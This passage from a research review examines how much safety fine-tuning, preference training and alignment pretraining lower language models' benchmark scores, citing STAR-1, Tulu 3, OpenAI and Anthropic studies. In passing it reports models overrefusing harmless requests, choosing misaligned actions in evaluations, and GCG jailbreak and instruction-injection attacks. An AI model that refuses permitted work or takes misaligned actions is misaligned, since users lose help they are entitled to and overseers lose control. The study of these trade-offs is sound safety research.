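Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, also trained on 1,000 examples for five passes, but found a much smaller drop in benchmark scores. They started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 think through a written safety policy before answering each one. GPT-4o graded the answers on three criteria. From the answers with full marks on all three, they selected a varied set of 1,000 and used it to fine-tune five models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

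| Parameters | Safety | Reasoning | Change in reasoning | Change on MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2% → 43.0% | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 7 billion | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4% → 57.4% | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| 8 billion | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 55.2% | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| 14 billion | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2% → 68.8% | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 32 billion | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% | +1.3 | +1.2 |

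On average, safety rose by 40.0 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. The reasoning score gives equal weight to five tests, although MMLU-Pro has 12,102 questions and AIME has 30. One AIME question therefore changes the overall score by two-thirds of a point, and the smallest model got two fewer right, which more than accounts for its decline. On MMLU-Pro, the only one of the five tests that can reliably detect a two-point loss, the models gained 0.2 points on average. Scores on the small tests moved in both directions. For example, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 5.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models and rose by 7.4 in the largest.

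The average also depends on how one counts gains. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety alignment, counting any rise as zero. By that rule, the average tax in the table would be 1.3 points, because the largest model's gain would no longer offset the other models' losses. If scores are noisy, this rule will produce a positive average tax even when the training does no harm.

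None of the five reasoning tests measures overrefusal, so a developer that looked only at the reasoning average would have missed a problem that users would notice quickly. After the training, two of the models complied with only 68.9% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When Wang and colleagues added 915 similar harmless requests to the training data, compliance rose to 78.1% and reasoning improved from 56.3% to 57.2%, but safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

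### Why the two studies disagree

Dividing the reasoning loss by the safety gain gives a rough price. For each ten-point gain in safety, s1.1-32B lost about five points of reasoning with DirectRefusal and 2.4 with SafeChain, while the STAR-1 models lost about 0.3. (The studies measured safety with different tests, so the ratios are only approximate.)

One likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues used a rate five times that of Wang and colleagues. Damage to other skills grows in proportion to step length under the first-order formula from Sun and colleagues.

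How closely the training data resembles the model's own output also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 SafeChain examples, its average reasoning score barely changed, at 60.6% compared with 60.4%. Huang and colleagues found that a DeepSeek reasoning model answered two fewer of GPQA's 198 questions correctly after training on SafeChain. They suspect that SafeChain did little damage because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled text the model would have produced anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because SafeChain lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 2.9 points even though that model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1.

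The length of the reasoning in the training examples has no consistent effect. The short thoughts in DirectRefusal badly damaged reasoning, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Perhaps short thoughts are harmless if they vary with the question. Nobody has changed the learning rate, the data and the starting model one at a time across these studies, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes to the difference.

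### The same data with different training methods

Sun and colleagues held the safety data fixed and varied the training method. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both in sequence. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried adding their own method for removing interference with general skills. StrongREJECT measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and IFEval measures whether it follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

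| Model | Safety training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | None added | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| | Both | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| | Both, with interference removed | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| | DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
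| | Both | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| | Both, with interference removed | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered Llama's score by one point on MMLU and ten points on IFEval, so a developer's estimate of the loss would depend on which benchmark it ran. DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 26 points and Qwen's by one, though it also left Qwen much less safe than Llama. The method that removes interference almost eliminated Qwen's loss on IFEval, but Qwen's MMLU score then fell by 2.9 points, so some of the loss apparently moved to another test.

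Mixing in general training data, an approach similar to InstructGPT's, recovered part of the loss. After both stages of safety training, it raised Llama's IFEval score from 43.3 to 59.2 but lowered its StrongREJECT score from 99.9 to 75.7, so the model regained some skill partly by becoming less safe.

Even a single technique can produce very different results. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts training to a small set of added weights, and researchers often recommend it for preserving skills. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which safety training with LoRA kept capabilities within 1% of their original level. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning and DPO with LoRA reduced Llama's IFEval score from 67.3 to 16.8.

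### Safety data inside a larger mixture

In the experiments described so far, safety training came last, with little or no later training to repair the damage. Developers usually mix safety examples with the other training data, and the corresponding experiment is to train again without them. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for post-training Llama models, did this for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the safety data changed the safety average but left most other skills roughly the same.

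Researchers also removed other kinds of data from the Tülu mixture. Leaving out the mathematics data substantially lowered scores on two mathematics tests, so the comparison could detect a large loss where one was expected. Tülu 3 is therefore good evidence that safety examples in a broad mixture need not seriously harm benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about losses of a point or two, and it doesn't cover the preference training and reinforcement learning that came after fine-tuning.

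Changing a mixture can alter scores for reasons unrelated to safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) approached the problem from the other side, by filtering out training examples that weaken a model's safety. It also included a control in which examples were removed at random. These are the results for Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters, where GCG is an automated jailbreak attack:

| Training data | GCG attacks that succeed | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
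|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 47.7% | 19.8% | 37.2% |
| Random examples removed | 52.0% | 21.3% | 45.2% |
| Unsafe examples removed | 37.0% | 22.4% | 46.1% |

Compared with the full data set, the safety filter seems to raise IFEval by nine points. But removing data at random raised it by eight, so the filter itself accounts for at most about one point. The full-data score also had a large reported uncertainty of 7.4 points. Without the random control, the result could easily have been taken as evidence that safety training makes models more capable.

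*Safety Mid-Training* shows a larger apparent gain. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and post-training. In this stage, the model learns from safety problems and general problems that all set out the goal, the relevant facts, the likely consequences and the best response. In Qwen3-8B, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the average score on general tests rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The smallest model's general score rose from 29.8% to 58.6%.

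The comparison model was the base model, which had not been trained on either kind of problem. The general problems could account for the whole gain, and may even hide a loss from the safety problems. Measuring the tax would require a third model put through the same training stage with only the general problems.

### Safety data in pretraining

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues has a matched baseline. The average loss was two to four points, but losses on some tests were larger. The table gives results for four of the seven tests, measured after all the models had gone through the same post-training.

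| Documents about well-behaved AI | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% | 49% |
| Throughout pretraining | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| In the last tenth only | 47% | 83% | 37% | 58% | 47% |
| In the last hundredth only | 47% | 83% | 36% | 63% | 47% |

When the documents appeared throughout pretraining, the model lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA. Adding them only in the last 1% of training avoided most of the loss on ARC Easy, but the MMLU score fell by six points. Late insertion was nearly as good for alignment. The model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

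It is unclear how much of this drop is due to the alignment content of the added text. The ordinary training text came from a collection whose makers had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Training another model on the same amount of synthetic text about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have separated the two effects. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one run of each kind, and they note that the order of the data differed between some runs.

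### What developers have published

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of this experiment with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's older reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, the second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no other safety training.

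OpenAI found no significant difference in capability on GPQA Diamond or on a set of programming problems. The training seems to have reduced capability by almost nothing, though OpenAI was testing its own model. But the training also had little benefit, and training that barely changes a model's behavior can be expected to have little effect on its capability. The first model behaved better on questions similar to its training documents, but on realistic conversations it generally did no better than the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI. On agentic tasks, all three models were about equally well aligned.

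An OpenAI experiment from June 2026 changed behaviour much more. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution and corrigibility (here, staying open to redirection). They compared it with a baseline model trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

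The safety data replaced ordinary data, so this design also measures the effect of losing that ordinary data. If using the 5% of computing on ordinary data would have added half a point to the model's programming score, the model loses that half point even if the safety examples do no damage. Leaving out the safety data without replacing it would miss this loss, because the comparison model would get less training. A developer with a fixed computing budget should care about both the damage and the lost ordinary training.

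Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The two models differed only in what earned a reward, so the gains did not come from the choice of topics. Such a pair is close to ideal for estimating an alignment tax. They report that training for beneficial traits did not impair instruction following.

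Anthropic has run similar experiments on its production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) varied the safety data for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They first used about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI system resists a temptation to misbehave, which reduced misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

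The main findings concern behaviour, so they don't measure the alignment tax. But they suggest that a developer can get a large effect from a small amount of good data, and less training probably carries less risk of damaging capabilities. The same work also showed that nearly all the harmlessness examples in Claude 4's safety training were conversations without tools, which Anthropic concluded was not enough for agents.

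There is even less evidence on training for deference. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained for corrigibility, but they did so in conversations and alongside 14 other traits. The *Autonomy Tax* study used agents with tools, but it covered only resistance to injected instructions. None of the studies above would be as useful to a developer as an experiment that trained an agent to accept correction and ask before exceeding its authority, and then measured how many long tasks it finished.

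### Whether the cost can be predicted

Since the loss varies so much between tests, it would help to know in advance which skills are at risk. Young's theory offers a way to predict this from a model's internal activity, which at any point is a list of $d$ numbers. It assumes that safety corresponds to a direction $v$ in that space and each skill to a direction $c$. Safety training shifts the activity by some amount $\delta$ of length at most $B$. The gain in safety $\Delta_S$ is how far the shift goes along $v$, and the change in skill $\Delta_C$ is how far it goes along $c$. If the angle between the directions is $\alpha$, the best possible trade-off is

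$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Suppose the angle between the two directions is 100 degrees, so they are slightly opposed. Training that aims only at safety gains $B$ units of safety and loses $0.17B$ units of skill. Training that allows no loss of skill still gains $0.98B$ units of safety, a reduction of less than 2%. At 135 degrees, the reduction is 29%. This may be why methods that remove interference can work well on some skills and poorly on others.

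The theory predicts a tax rate for each skill,

$$\tau_i = \langle v, c_i \rangle^2 = \cos^2\alpha_i$$

which researchers could estimate before any safety training. They would then train the model and check whether the skills with the highest rates lost the most.

The rate can indicate how strongly safety training should affect a skill, but not whether it will help or harm. Angles of 80 and 100 degrees both give a rate of 0.03, but a step towards safety improves the skill at 80 degrees and harms it at 100. Young treats an angle of zero as the worst case, in which every gain in safety reduces skill by an equal amount. Under the definitions above, however, safety and skill would rise together at zero degrees, and the worst case would be 180 degrees.

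Young also predicts that as models grow, some skills' overlap with safety will shrink in proportion to $1/d$, because it arises only from packing many features into limited space. Arithmetic and translation should belong to this group. Other skills overlap with safety by nature. Persuasive writing, for example, draws on the same understanding of the reader as manipulation, so its tax should level off above zero however large the model gets.

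Nobody has tested the predictions in Young's paper, which contains no experiments. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings but does not count this as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. One of the fits is also doubtful. Young cites Huang and colleagues for the claim that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, but their main experiments tested only reasoning. Sun and colleagues' results do show that the harm varies by task, which is the least surprising part of the theory.

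### How far the results carry to frontier models

The largest losses probably would not occur in a frontier model. A developer would not end training with a thousand identical refusals and then release the model without noticing that it had stopped reasoning. Developers mix safety examples with many examples that teach other skills, which seems to have prevented serious losses in Tülu 3.

Model size may help, but the evidence is mixed. The largest STAR-1 model was the only one whose reasoning score rose, but it was also the safest to begin with, so the training had less to change. Huang and colleagues' 31-point loss occurred in a model with the same number of parameters, so size doesn't prevent losses from badly chosen data.

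Other differences could make safety training lower scores more in frontier models than in the open experiments. Those experiments mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues note that the public safety data they used focus on misuse and toxicity. A frontier developer also trains for honesty, restraint and deference, in several stages and across far more situations. Most of the tests are short questions, on which this broader training matters little, and the models in Tice and colleagues' study could not attempt realistic agentic tasks.

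Together, the experiments make it unlikely that careful safety training lowers a frontier model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning by ten points, since much cruder methods have often lowered small models' scores by less. They can't distinguish a loss of two points from none. They also provide hardly any basis for estimating how training for deference affects long agentic work.

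An ablation by a developer would avoid most of this guesswork, because it would use the real model, the real data mixture and the tests that customers care about. Developers evidently have the means. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that version's normal post-training. The published ablations cover single components, such as OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training for GPT-5 Mini and its documents about well-behaved AI. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published capability scores for a flagship model trained both with and without its full safety training.
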